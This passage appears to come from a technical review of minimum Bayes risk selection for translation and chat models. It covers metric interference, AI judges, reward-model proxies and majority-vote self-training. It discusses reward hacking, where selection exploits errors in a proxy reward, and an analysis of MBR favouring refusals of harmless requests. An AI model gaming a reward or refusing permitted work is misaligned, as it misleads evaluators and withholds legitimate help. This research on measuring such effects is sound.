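MBR selection clearly neither prevents nor guarantees a high rank. Wenyiil and Yolu both used it and started from the same base model, but they differed in their training and in the language pair where each did best. None of these entries can be compared with an otherwise identical system that didn't use selection, so the competition doesn't measure how much selection contributed. The competition is much better evidence about metrics, because people and metrics ranked the same outputs.

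The organisers could not afford to have people rate all the entries, so they used the automatic ranking to choose about 18 per language pair. Optimising the metrics can therefore get a system selected for human rating, while a system that the metrics underrate may be left out. An entry that nobody rated keeps its automatic rank as its official result.

### How selection distorts related metrics

*Adding Chocolate to Mint* calls this problem metric interference, which means using the same metric, or a related one, both to improve a system and to evaluate it. The paper studies the problem one segment at a time, mainly for English to Chinese, and compares three setups: the 7-billion-parameter Tower-v2 with greedy decoding, the same model with MBR selection over 20 candidates, and the 70-billion-parameter version with greedy decoding.

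Moving from the small model to the large one improves translations without using a metric to select them. In that comparison, COMET and chrF agreed on whether a translation had improved for more than 70% of segments. When the small model used COMET to select translations, the two metrics agreed for about 63% of segments, and in roughly a third COMET rose but chrF did not. Even where chrF did not change, COMET tended to rise by almost 2 points. Between ordinary systems, a COMET gain of that size would mean that people preferred the higher-scoring one about 95% of the time.

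Selecting with BLEURT also inflated COMET scores, though by less. The two metrics' scores for individual translations had a correlation of 0.75, which is useful when both scores reflect quality but harmful when they share an error.

COMET scores showed the same distortion relative to human ratings. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* compared Tower-v2 with GPT-4 on the WMT24 English-to-Chinese data. GPT-4 was the raters' favourite and had not used COMET. For a given difference in human score, Tower-v2's translations had a larger COMET advantage than GPT-4's did.

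The paper's proposed correction, MintAdjust, estimates the COMET score that a translation would have received if nobody had selected for it:

1. Collect translations from systems that did not use COMET, and score them with COMET and several other metrics.
2. Train a random forest, which averages the predictions of many small decision trees, to predict COMET from the other metrics.
3. Score the optimised system's translations with those other metrics.
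4. Replace COMET's own scores with the predicted ones.

If COMET gives a selected translation 90, but unselected translations with similar scores on the other metrics usually get 86, the corrected score is 86. The method doesn't need human ratings, but the evaluator has to know which metric the system used for selection.

The test was whether the metric ranked Tower-v2 against other WMT24 systems as people had. The strongest rivals in the table are GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Soft pairwise accuracy compares the statistical confidence that one system beats another under human ratings and under a metric. For each pair of systems, it takes one minus the absolute difference between the two *p*-values, so 1 is perfect agreement. If the human ratings give a *p*-value of 0.02 and the metric gives 0.30, the pair scores 0.72.

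| Method | Against all rivals | Against the strongest rivals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| xCOMET | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| COMET, uncorrected | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| Combined ranking, as at WMT24 | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| MintAdjust | 0.828 | 0.685 |

MintAdjust scored barely higher than uncorrected COMET against all rivals, and 0.007 higher against the strongest. A version that used only reference-based metrics as inputs, and learned from all the other systems, reached 0.866 against all rivals. That was the best result of 18 variants on the same test data, so it is probably too high. Selection with COMET also inflates the other learned metrics that MintAdjust uses as inputs, so the method still has some of the problem it is meant to solve.

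COMET did no worse than MetricX or xCOMET, even though Tower-v2 had optimised it, so switching to another learned metric would not have produced a fairer ranking here. However, all of these comparisons involve one optimised system, and a different utility or a smaller candidate pool could change the result.

### How far the ratings reach

Human ratings show that some of the improvements are real. Professional translators preferred selection with BLEURT to beam search and selection with an ensemble to greedy decoding. The ratings also show that a developer cannot use a learned metric to determine how much translations improved, or even whether they improved, once selection has used that metric or a similar one.

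The ratings also contain errors. With one rater per segment, nobody can tell a strict rater from a bad translation, and averaging over 400 segments doesn't remove a habit that the raters share, such as overlooking a wrong number in a fluent sentence. Human reference translations can also be wrong. In the 2021 study, the German-to-English human translation had a worse error score than every machine output, and on inspection it did contain critical errors. At WMT25, the human translations were in the winning group for only 6 of 15 language pairs.

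Rating methods also differ in quality. WMT25 used Error Span Annotation for most of its language pairs. In this method, a person marks the errors in a segment and then scores it from 0 to 100. *Remedy* (2025), which presents a translation metric trained on human preferences, groups this method with those that use crowdsourced ratings and describes MQM as more reliable for good translations. The WMT25 annotators varied by language, from professional translators for Estonian to a paid expert crowd for Ukrainian and Russian, so part of a gap between two languages may be due to who did the rating.

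Most of the controlled evidence comes from old models and short texts. The favourable study used a model with 375 million parameters, and Gemini 1.0 Pro is several generations behind current systems. If better base models make selection less useful, today's models may gain even less from selection with a single metric. But newer metrics may also make fewer errors, and we can't tell from these ratings which change matters more.

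Selecting one sentence at a time can also create faults that are visible only across sentences. If a contract uses the same word throughout, selection might translate it as "agreement" in one sentence and "contract" in the next, and each choice could be the best available for its own sentence. A rater who reads the whole document can mark the inconsistency, as the 2021 raters could. WMT25 moved to segments of about 100 words within whole documents. In a longer text, a wrong detail makes up a smaller share of what the utility compares, but a translator would still count it as a major error.

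## Experiments with chat models, AI judges and reward models

Open-ended chat prompts rarely have a single right answer, so researchers usually have another model grade the responses. The selecting and grading models may then share biases, such as scoring longer answers higher. A higher grade is evidence of a better response only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes.

### Selecting responses with an AI judge

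Wu and colleagues tested MBR selection on Meta's Llama 2 chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and its Llama 3 chat models with 8 and 70 billion. They drew 30 candidates per prompt at a temperature of 0.3 and used the 7-billion-parameter Prometheus as the judge. GPT-4o graded the selected responses on two benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 prompts and measures how often the grader prefers the model's response to GPT-4's, with a correction for length. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn conversations, which the grader scores from 1 to 10. The table gives the average change from greedy decoding across the five models.

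| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0 (percentage points) | MT-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beam search | −0.50 | −0.09 |
| Longest of 30 candidates | −3.51 | −0.04 |
| Best-of-30 with Prometheus | +1.74 | +0.13 |
| MBR with ROUGE (word overlap) | +1.33 | +0.11 |
| MBR with BERTScore | +1.50 | +0.08 |
| MBR with an embedding model | −1.42 | +0.03 |
| MBR with Prometheus | +3.62 | +0.28 |

With the same judge, MBR selection gained about twice as much as best-of-*N*. It raised the win rate of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 to 23.4%, slightly above the 22.8% that the 70-billion-parameter version reached with greedy decoding. The judge also improved the two 70-billion-parameter models, although it was a tenth of their size.

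Wu and colleagues suggest that the embedding model did badly because it could not detect subtle differences between similar responses. The problem seems specific to that embedding model. On two of the Llama 2 models, using it lowered AlpacaEval scores by 1.45 points, while using another embedding model raised them by 1.60.

Greedy decoding is a weak baseline here. On the same two models, a single response from nucleus sampling beat it by up to 1.5 points. MBR beat it by 1.85 points with ROUGE and by 3.35 with Prometheus. Word-overlap consensus therefore added little to what a better sampling setting could achieve, while the judge added considerably more.

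For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, the gains levelled off at about 20 candidates. Raising the temperature helped at first, but performance fell quickly above 1.0 as individual candidates got worse. Translation experiments had found a similar trade-off between variety and quality.

### Why MBR beat best-of-*N* with the same judge

The advantage held for all six judges that Wu and colleagues compared on MT-Bench. The table again gives the average gain over greedy decoding.

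| Judge | Best-of-30 | MBR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prometheus 2, 7B | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Prometheus 2, 8x7B | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| JudgeLM, 7B | −0.01 | 0.22 |
| JudgeLM, 33B | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3, 70B | 0.06 | 0.41 |

A larger judge from the same family always improved MBR selection, but the larger Llama 3 judge made best-of-*N* slightly worse.

Wu and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that these judges grade poorly without a reference, so even an imperfect reference helps them. The other is smoothing, in which averaging 30 scores reduces the effect of any single mistake by the judge. As theory predicts, averaging cancels pairwise noise but leaves candidate-level errors in place.

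Coarse scores may also hurt best-of-*N*. Prometheus gives whole numbers from 1 to 5, so at least six of any 30 candidates must share a score, and best-of-*N* often has to break ties. An average of 30 such scores can take 121 different values, so ties are much rarer. Researchers could separate these explanations by having the judge grade each response 30 times without a reference and averaging the results. If best-of-*N* then matched MBR, smoothing and finer scores would explain its deficit.

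A good enough reference-free scorer can produce a similar gain without averaging. Best-of-30 selection with Starling, a reward model that also has 7 billion parameters, gained 0.34 on MT-Bench, slightly more than MBR selection with Prometheus. Wu and colleagues point out that Starling gives continuous scores and does much better than Prometheus on the chat portion of a reward-model benchmark.

The instructions to the Llama 3 judges could also make shared mistakes worse. They describe the reference as "the best possible answer provided by a human expert", although in MBR selection it is another sample from the chat model. They also tell the judge that a good answer should have the same content and style as the reference. If most samples contain the same false claim, a judge that follows these instructions will penalise a candidate that corrects it.

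### How independent the grading was

The judgements of Prometheus and GPT-4o are not independent, even though they are different models. Wu and colleagues report that Prometheus agrees closely with GPT-4 as well as with people, and they cite it as an example of training small judges on evaluations from stronger models. AlpacaEval also compares each response with one from GPT-4. Part of the gain could therefore come from a style that all three models favour. Kovacs and colleagues found a similar problem in translation, where neural metrics overrated outputs that a different neural metric had selected.

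To check for bias toward the grader, Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o score individual candidates and compared its ranking with the MBR ranking. The average rank correlation was only 0.12 for Prometheus and at most 0.14 for any judge, so they conclude that the judges are unlikely to be overly biased toward GPT-4o. But a low correlation can't rule out a shared preference, because the small amount of agreement could be about style. Judges with higher correlations also tended to produce larger gains.

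MBR selection with Prometheus chose somewhat longer responses than greedy decoding or best-of-*N* did, but length alone does not explain the result, because always taking the longest candidate lowered the scores on both benchmarks. Formatting also changed little, with 72% of the MBR responses from the Llama 3 models containing a list, compared with 70% of the greedy ones. Shared preferences for tone or certain kinds of detail are harder to measure this way.

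Selection improved results in most categories of prompt, with the largest gains in technical writing, recommendations and creative writing, and smaller ones in mathematics and coding. Wu and colleagues suggest that the gains are smaller on reasoning problems because these have fewer good candidates and are harder to judge. A grader's taste also influences scores most in writing, so the same pattern would appear if some of the gain were stylistic.

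Another experiment suggests that shared taste does not explain all of the gain. In universal self-consistency, a chat model reads all 30 of its own responses and picks the most typical one. The prompt told it to ignore quality and consider only consistency. On two Llama 3.1 models, this gained 2.35 points on AlpacaEval, about half of the 4.85 that MBR selection with Prometheus gained. Much of the benefit therefore doesn't require judging which response is better, although some of it may again reflect the weakness of greedy decoding.

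The most independent evidence is a small human study with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. Four volunteers judged 60 pairs of responses for each comparison. They preferred the MBR response to the greedy one in 18 pairs, preferred the greedy one in 10, and called 32 equal. When comparing best-of-*N* with greedy decoding, they preferred best-of-*N* in 13 pairs and greedy in 11, and called 36 equal.

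These results point in the same direction as GPT-4o's grades, but they are weak evidence. If people had no real preference, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 10 would occur about 18% of the time. Wu and colleagues write that the study rules out reward hacking in their experiments, but 60 pairs are too few to establish that. In a stronger test, raters who check factual claims would make several hundred blind comparisons between the MBR response and a random candidate from the same batch.

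### Adding consensus to a reward model

Jinnai and colleagues tested their combined rule, MBR-BoN, which scores each response by its reward plus *β* times its average similarity to the other samples.

The experiments used up to 128 responses per prompt from each of two models, Mistral (7 billion parameters) and Dolly (3 billion). The prompts came from AlpacaFarm (general instructions) and two Anthropic datasets about helpfulness and harmlessness. Three reward models served as proxies, and a fourth, Eurus, served as the gold standard. On AlpacaFarm, the proxies' rankings correlated with those of Eurus at 0.32 to 0.40, low enough to make reward hacking a serious risk.

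In most settings, MBR-BoN scored higher on Eurus than either best-of-*N* or pure MBR selection, but lower than best-of-*N* on the proxy. This is consistent with best-of-*N* exploiting errors in the proxy. Computing the similarity term for 128 responses took only 2 seconds, compared with 134 seconds to generate them.

However, Jinnai and colleagues used Eurus both to choose *β* and to evaluate the results. For each proxy and dataset, they tried values from one millionth to 20 on 1,000 development prompts and kept the one with the best Eurus score. Since the smallest value is practically best-of-*N*, the tuned method could hardly do worse than best-of-*N* on those prompts. The test prompts were new, but they had still used Eurus scores to set how much the method relied on the proxy, and best-of-*N* had no similar tuning.

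In practice a developer has no gold scorer, but a few human ratings might be enough to choose *β*. Jinnai and colleagues found that as few as 10 development prompts gave a value of *β* that beat best-of-*N*. A fairer test would use one group of people's ratings to choose *β* and another group's to evaluate the responses. Jinnai and colleagues did no human evaluation, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

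The results also show that evaluating with a scorer related to the proxy can hide reward hacking. Two of the proxies, SHP-Large and SHP-XL, were trained with the same procedure, and their rankings correlated at 0.66. When one was used for selection and the other for evaluation, the best *β* was close to zero and the MBR term brought little or no benefit. When SHP-Large was used for selection and less similar reward models for evaluation, the best *β* was between 0.1 and 1. A developer who evaluated SHP-Large only with SHP-XL would have concluded that best-of-*N* did not need the MBR term.

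### How large the gains are

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, repeated the comparison with five proxies on the same three sets of prompts. They used 128 responses from Mistral and again tuned and evaluated with Eurus. For four of the 15 settings, the table gives the percentage of prompts on which each method beat best-of-*N*, counting a tie as half a win.

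| Prompts and proxy | Proxy's correlation with Eurus | Random sample | Pure MBR | MBR-BoN | Length term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlpacaFarm, OASST | 0.39 | 20.5 | 36.0 | 50.6 | 52.0 |
| AlpacaFarm, RM-Mistral-7B | 0.62 | 3.0 | 13.0 | 49.9 | 50.8 |
| Helpfulness, SHP-Large | 0.38 | 23.7 | 39.2 | 52.4 | 49.9 |
| Harmlessness, SHP-Large | 0.09 | 52.7 | 57.4 | 62.2 | 54.8 |

MBR-BoN had a win rate above 50% in 10 of the 15 settings, but above 53% in only two. Both used harmlessness prompts and proxies that correlated weakly with Eurus (0.09 and 0.14). With the weaker of these proxies, even a random sample beat best-of-*N* slightly more than half the time. The MBR term therefore mainly protects against a very bad proxy.

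Pure MBR selection does not use a reward model, so it does worse than best-of-*N* when a good proxy reward model can identify much better responses. On AlpacaFarm, it won only 13.0% of comparisons against best-of-*N* with RM-Mistral-7B, while a random sample won 3.0%. A more independent evaluator might show a smaller difference, since a correlation of 0.62 between two reward models could reflect shared training data as well as accuracy.

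The last column of the table shows a much simpler remedy. Ichihara and colleagues dropped the similarity term and subtracted *β* divided by the response's length in tokens, which penalises short answers. This method's win rate was higher than MBR-BoN's in nine of the 15 settings, lower in five and equal in one.

A length bonus contains no information about consensus, so it may have succeeded simply because Eurus gives longer answers higher rewards. On AlpacaFarm, Eurus's reward tended to fall as a response's probability rose (a correlation of −0.22), and longer responses had much lower probabilities (−0.88). These correlations suggest that Eurus favors length on that dataset, although it showed no such pattern on the harmlessness prompts. Human ratings of responses matched for length would be a better test.

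The link between length and probability also explains why the more familiar KL penalty failed. For a single response, the penalty in effect rewards high probability, and therefore short answers. Even with the smallest *β* tested, adding it to best-of-*N* never raised the win rate above 50%, and in one setting lowered it to 13.9%.

### What the similarity term assumes about errors

Ichihara and colleagues explain the restraint as protection against the worst case. A simplified version of their argument needs only one step. Write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, *R(y) = T(y) + e(y)*, and let *C(y, y′)* = 1 − *u(y, y′)* be the distance between two responses. Suppose that the errors for any two responses differ by at most *β* times this distance. Averaging over the *N* samples then gives

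$$T(y) \;\geq\; R(y) - \frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{y'} C(y, y') - \bar{e}$$

where *ē* is the average error over the samples. It is the same for every candidate, so it can't affect the ranking. The other two terms on the right are the MBR-BoN score, apart from a constant. The rule therefore picks the response with the highest guaranteed true reward, given the assumption about errors.

That assumption can fail. If two responses differ only in a date, the distance between them might be 0.02, and with *β* = 0.5 the assumption allows their errors to differ by at most 0.01. A reward model that is insensitive to dates would overrate the wrong response by far more. An error that affects every sample equally is also missed, because it becomes part of *ē*.

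Ichihara and colleagues did not check whether real reward errors meet their conditions. Their theorem also covers a different version of the method, which samples a response from an optimised distribution. That version had win rates between 49.5% and 51.2%, so it hardly differed from best-of-*N*. Ichihara and colleagues warn that protecting against the worst case can reduce performance when the proxy is already good.

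The utility can also include a reward. Jinnai and Ariu (2024), in *Hyperparameter-Free Approach for Faster Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, note that this rules out a shortcut that merges all the pseudo-references into one. Their method works with any utility. It compares the candidates with a few pseudo-references, drops the lower-scoring half, and repeats with more pseudo-references. In tests on translation, summarisation and image captioning, it was roughly four to eight times faster than comparing every pair, with little loss of quality. But if the reward depends only on the candidate, its error is the same for every pseudo-reference, so neither full averaging nor this faster method reduces it. Only the similarity part of the utility can offset that error.

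### Letting the reward weight the votes

Fernandez Astudillo, Sultan and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk*, apply the reward to the pseudo-references instead of the candidates. They start from the usual goal of reinforcement learning for chat models, which is to raise the expected reward while staying close to the original model *p*. The best possible distribution under that goal is proportional to *p(y)* exp(*R(y)*/*β*). Sampling from it directly is impractical, so they sample from *p* and reweight the samples:

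$$\hat{h} = \arg\max_h \sum_n w_n\, u(h, y_n), \qquad w_n = \frac{\exp(R(y_n)/\beta)}{\sum_m \exp(R(y_m)/\beta)}$$

With a large *β*, every sample has the same weight and the rule is ordinary MBR selection. As *β* approaches zero, the sample with the highest reward gets all the weight, and the rule becomes best-of-*N* when the utility is exact match.

Suppose eight samples give the same wrong answer with a reward of 0.6, and one gives the right answer with a reward of 0.9. With *β* = 0.1, the right answer has as much weight as *e*³, or about 20, wrong ones, so it wins. It would lose if 25 samples gave the wrong answer. If the reward model overrates one sample by 0.2, that sample's weight is multiplied by about 7, but enough other samples can still outweigh it. With *β* = 0.001, an advantage of 0.01 multiplies a sample's weight by about 22,000, so the other samples can rarely offset the reward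 model's errors.

Fernandez Astudillo and colleagues tested this on 500 mathematics problems and 164 programming tasks, with up to 256 samples per problem. The chat models had between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. The scorers were process reward models, which grade each step of a solution. The utility was exact match on the final answer for mathematics and ROUGE for code.

Neither best-of-*N* nor majority voting weighted by reward was better for every model, but the new rule generally matched or beat the better of the two. Its advantage over both was largest with IBM's Granite models on mathematics. On the programming tasks, it came close to best-of-*N*, the strongest baseline there, even though the reward model was tuned for mathematics.

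This evaluation is more independent than the one in the chat experiments because it uses known answers and unit tests instead of another model's preferences. *β* was also tuned on separate problems with known answers. The best value was 0.1 for most models, but 0.001 for a small model paired with a much stronger reward model, where the reward needed little restraint. Novosad's speech experiments show the opposite case, in which sharp weights from an unreliable scorer made transcripts worse and mild weights helped. It is unclear whether the method would help with open-ended answers, because they seldom match exactly and have no unit tests.

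### Minority answers and diversity

The available measurements do not show that selecting the most central response makes individual chat responses blander. In Wu and colleagues' test, MBR responses from the Llama 3 models had a slightly higher ratio of distinct words to total words than greedy ones (0.521 against 0.514). The judge's rubric includes depth, creativity and detail, which helps to explain this result. Its scores depend on more than similarity to the other samples, and this can offset the tendency to select typical responses.

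In the router example from Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli, selection with BLEURT chose a mixture of repair steps and a replacement email. Choosing within the largest group of similar responses would keep each response coherent, but users would receive less variety because the less common kind of response would become rarer. For example, if the model writes emails 40% of the time, emails would form the larger group in only about 14% of 30-sample batches, with ties split evenly.

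*Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* converts each sampled response into a simpler form, such as a set of answers, and computes the best response in that form instead of choosing one of the samples. It reports better results than beam search and self-consistency on question answering, summarisation and translation. However, its rule for sets keeps only items that appear in at least half of the samples, so it removes minority answers.

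One of the paper's examples asks which ocean borders the United States and lists the Pacific and the Atlantic as correct. Suppose 60% of the samples name only the Pacific, 30% name both, and 10% name only the Atlantic. The rule leaves out the Atlantic because it appears in only 40% of the samples. The paper applies the same rule to summaries, keeping a factual relation only if at least half of the sampled summaries contain it. This can remove invented facts that appear in a few samples, but it also removes true details that most samples omit. The criticism that the rule is conservative is justified here, though a developer can reduce the problem by penalizing omissions more than additions.

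For ambiguous questions, the paper suggests asking the model to answer with probabilities, for example an 80% chance of sun, 15% of cloud and 5% of rain. Under a loss based on KL divergence, the best combined answer is the average of the sampled probabilities. If one sample gives (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) and another gives (0.20, 0.30, 0.50), the result is (0.50, 0.225, 0.275). Averaging keeps minority possibilities in the answer with an appropriate weight, so the consensus loses less information.

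### When to abstain

The Bayes risk, the expected loss that remains after selection, can help a system decide when to abstain. When the answers are probabilities, the risk can distinguish between sets of samples that have the same average. If every sample gives two outcomes equal probability, the risk is zero because the samples agree, and the system can report that both outcomes are possible. If half of the samples assign probability 1 to one outcome and half assign it to the other, the average is the same but the risk is one bit, the highest possible for two outcomes, and the system has reason to abstain.

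An answer with low risk can still be wrong. *Task-Awareness* proves that, when a true answer exists, the Bayes risk is never higher than the average distance between the samples and that answer. High risk therefore guarantees that the samples are far from the truth on average. In the earlier example, where 70% of samples name Sydney and 30% name Canberra, the Bayes risk under exact match is only 0.30, but the share of wrong samples is 0.70. An independent test has to compare the risk with known correct answers and, in particular, count the wrong answers that the system rated as low risk.

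MBR selection can also produce unintended refusals, because refusals tend to resemble each other. Suppose 30% of a model's samples refuse a request and 70% answer it in various ways. If the utility is 0.9 between two refusals, 0.3 between two answers and 0.1 between a refusal and an answer, a refusal scores 0.34 and an answer scores 0.24, so the rule would select a refusal even though most of the samples are answers. This is useful for dangerous requests but a fault for harmless ones. The effect might partly explain why pure MBR selection did better on harmlessness than on helpfulness with the SHP-Large proxy, but the win rates can't show whether it does. To find out, researchers would need to count refusals before and after selection, separately for harmful and harmless prompts.

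## Training a model on the selected outputs

When a developer trains a model on selected responses, a mistake in selection can also enter the pseudo-references for the next round.

### The training loop

1. Draw several responses to each prompt from the current model.
2. Score them against each other with the utility.
3. Train the model on the highest scorers, or train it to prefer each highest scorer to the lowest scorer for the same prompt.
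4. Repeat with the newly trained model, on the same prompts or new ones.

Training on the winners alone simply raises the probability of each selected text. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the loser as well. For a winner *w* and a loser *l*, it minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(w)}{\pi_0(w)} - \log\frac{\pi(l)}{\pi_0(l)}\right]\right)$$

*π* is the model in training, *π₀* is a fixed copy from before training, and *σ* maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the winner gains probability relative to the loser. The loss uses only the order of the two responses, so a narrow win counts as much as a clear one.

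The winner's measured utility tends to be too high and the loser's too low. In the earlier example, true utility had a standard deviation of 0.1 and candidate-level error had a standard deviation of 0.05. If averaging has removed the noise, the best and worst of 12 candidates differ by about 0.36 in measured utility, of which about 0.07 is error.

The biggest change from run-time selection is that the pseudo-references no longer come from a fixed distribution, because each round of training changes the model that generates them. Suppose the utility slightly overrates long answers. In the first round, most pseudo-references are short, which lowers the scores of long candidates because they differ from most of the references. After training, the model writes longer answers, so the next round's pseudo-references also reflect the utility's bias and lower the scores of long candidates less.

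The loop can also reduce a model's errors. In the earlier example of a translation model that sometimes copies the source, MBR selects a copy only when copies make up more than about 31% of the samples. With large batches, a model that initially produces 20% copies would train almost entirely on real translations. If it started at 40%, it would train almost entirely on copies.

### Results in translation and chat

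Finkelstein and Freitag's *MBR and QE Finetuning* (2024) trained translation models on MBR-selected outputs. Models trained on their own selected outputs beat their starting versions, and training on a large language model's selected outputs gave better results than training on human translations. The same year, Guttmann and colleagues explored several rounds of this process in *Chasing COMET*, with COMET as the utility, and Yang and colleagues used MBR scores to build preference pairs for DPO.

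Much of the evidence for these gains comes from neural metrics, so metric bias is again a concern, and it is harder to spot in a trained model. An evaluator may know to distrust COMET scores when a system selects with COMET at run time, but a model trained on the selected outputs can carry the same bias in its ordinary greedy output.

Wu and colleagues trained the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 with three rounds of DPO, using MBR with Prometheus as the utility to choose the preference pairs. Its AlpacaEval 2.0 score rose from 8.24% to 15.3%, compared with 12.8% when best-of-*N* chose the pairs. Its MT-Bench score rose by 0.90 points but had levelled off by the third round. The trained models with greedy decoding generally performed as well as the starting models with MBR selection.

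Self-training started from a version of Llama 2 that had only had supervised fine-tuning. Meta's chat version of the same model scored 19.0% with greedy decoding, so three rounds of self-training closed about two thirds of the gap between the two, without any human preference labels for the new prompts. As in the run-time experiments, however, GPT-4o did the grading and may share some of Prometheus's biases. The flat MT-Bench score could mean that the later AlpacaEval gains were partly stylistic, but MT-Bench has only 80 conversations and may have missed a small improvement.

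Jinnai and colleagues found that models trained on preference pairs chosen by MBR-BoN, which adds average similarity to the reward, beat models trained on pairs chosen by the reward alone. The similarity term may have kept some responses that exploit the reward model from being labeled as preferred. In their run-time tests, best-of-*N* got worse beyond 32 samples when the reward model had little training data.

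### Majority voting as a reward

Test-time reinforcement learning rewards responses that match the majority answer. This is the same loop, with exact match on the final answer as the utility.

The feedback follows from the formula that Fernandez Astudillo and colleagues used to weight votes, in which the best distribution is proportional to *p(y)* exp(*R*/*β*). Here *p* is the current model. If answer *a* wins the vote, its responses have reward 1 and all others have reward 0, so after one round

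$$\frac{p'_a}{1-p'_a} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p_a}{1-p_a}$$

Each time an answer is selected, training multiplies its odds by the same factor, whether or not the answer is right. Suppose the factor is 1.5 and the model starts with 40% of its probability on one wrong answer, 30% on the right answer, and the rest spread over other wrong answers.

| Votes won by the wrong answer | Wrong answer | Right answer |
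| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 40% | 30% |
| 1 | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 60% | 20% |
| 3 | 69% | 15% |
| 4 | 77% | 11% |

With 64 samples, the right answer has about a 15% chance of beating the wrong one in the first vote. If it loses, its chance of winning the next vote is below 1%. If it wins, its share rises to 39% and the wrong answer's falls to 35%, so the feedback then favours the right answer. Real updates are usually much smaller, so the lead may change several times before one answer stays ahead.

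### The early race between two answers

In *The Race Is Decided Early!*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) study how often the runner-up overtakes the leader. If two answers start close together and each has its own parameter, the runner-up wins with the probability that a standard normal random number exceeds the initial gap between them. The gap is the difference in their log probabilities, measured in units of the noise that accumulates from sampling the votes. The runner-up's chance of winning is 50% when the gap is zero, 16% when it is one unit, and about 2% when it is two units.

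The unit of noise grows with the square root of the learning rate, so cutting the rate to a quarter halves the unit. A gap of one unit then becomes a gap of two, and the runner-up's chance of winning drops from 16% to 2%. A lower learning rate is normally the cautious choice, but here it makes the initial leader more likely to win even when that leader is wrong.

In a real network the answers share parameters, so raising one answer's score also changes the others. If a leading answer's score is closely tied to those of the losing answers, it falls with them. The simple law ignores this effect, and it fit the results of actual training only with a step size 12 to 40 times too large. Hwang and colleagues included the effect in simulations run before training, which predicted the winners better than a logistic regression fitted to the actual outcomes.

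The experiments used three models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and multiple-choice questions with ten options. A question counted as decided when one option reached a probability of 95%. Among the questions that the researchers kept training on, up to a total of 300 steps, 1,792 were decided and none of these later changed its answer. The researchers had picked 500 questions to cover a range of gaps, and for the smallest Qwen model, the leading answer was wrong and the runner-up right on 113 of them. On such questions, training ends at the right answer only if the runner-up overtakes the leading answer.

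This is strong evidence of lock-in for this kind of training, but the setting is narrow. Each answer was a single letter, and the training had no term that encouraged exploration or kept the model near its starting point. It is unclear how well the law would predict the behaviour of a model that writes long solutions, since such a model can reach the same wrong answer in many ways.

### What happens to individual problems

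*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* tracked individual mathematics problems through training with written solutions. Early on, the winning answer to a problem often changed from one step to the next. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the correct answer made up 41.1% of the samples during this period and 3.3% after the winning answer stopped changing.

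On problems that ended with a wrong answer, the correct answer won nearly 58% of the early votes and almost none in the last third of training. Some decline was inevitable because the researchers chose these problems by their outcome. But the high starting figure shows that many of the errors arose during training.

The study's main comparison is less convincing. It reports that 21.6% of problems "degraded" in training while the model "learned" only 0.7%, but it defines the two categories very differently. A problem that started at 50% accuracy or more counted as degraded if it fell by over 20 points, whereas a learned problem had to start below 15% and reach at least 50%. A problem that rose from 20% to 100% counted as "marginal stable", so the comparison leaves out many improvements.

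The Llama figures on MATH-500 are also hard to reconcile with each other. The study classifies 60.2% of problems as degraded to some extent and only 2.8% as reliably right throughout, yet reports that average accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. Even with every category at its upper limit, and the reported average fall of 63 points for the main degraded group, final accuracy could reach only about 45%. Degradation was much less common in the other models. The main degraded group contained 13.8% of problems for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and 0.8% for the newer Qwen3-4B, which already solved most problems reliably at the start.

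*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* reports that the majority answer is wrong more often on harder problems. After majority-vote training, a small mathematics model solved 95.0% of the easiest MATH-500 problems and 47.0% of the hardest. In a test on logic puzzles, majority-vote training lowered the model's average accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%. This training can therefore make a model worse when too many of its initial majority answers are wrong.

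### Why average accuracy usually rises

Such falls in accuracy are uncommon. Mehrish tested seven models on mathematics and science questions, in 42 combinations of model and test set. Majority-vote training raised accuracy by an average of 20.4 points over the untrained models and lowered it in only two combinations.

Some of that gain may come from learning to finish and format an answer. In the tool-verification study, majority-vote training raised one model's accuracy on the easiest problems from 25.9% to 95.0%, and 25.9% is surprisingly low for a model trained specifically on mathematics. A few of Mehrish's baselines also look odd. The untrained Llama-3.1-8B scored 48.6% on MATH-500 overall but only 5.9% and 4.8% on the two hardest levels, which make up just over half the set, so it would have needed about 96% on the remaining problems to reach its overall score.

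Formatting can't be the whole explanation, though, because majority-vote training also corrects wrong majority answers on problems outside the training set. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) reports an experiment that trained Qwen3-4B on one set of mathematics problems and tested it on another. Before training, the majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest test problems. After 20 training steps, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. Of the problems where the majority started out right, only 4.4% became wrong.

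Wilson and colleagues' explanation is that each training step combines the updates from many problems. At batch sizes of 64 to 128, a problem's own update accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. It matters more whether the errors from different problems push the model in the same direction. They recorded the gradient of every response, then calculated the update the whole batch would produce with majority votes and with true labels. In the first batch, 76 problems had a wrong majority. The majority-vote update still raised the expected true reward on 82% of them, because the updates from other problems outweighed the effect of the wrong label.

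The arithmetic resembles the averaging of pairwise noise. If *B* updates have typical size *s* and average alignment *ρ* with each other, their sum has size

$$s\sqrt{B\,(1 + (B-1)\rho)}$$

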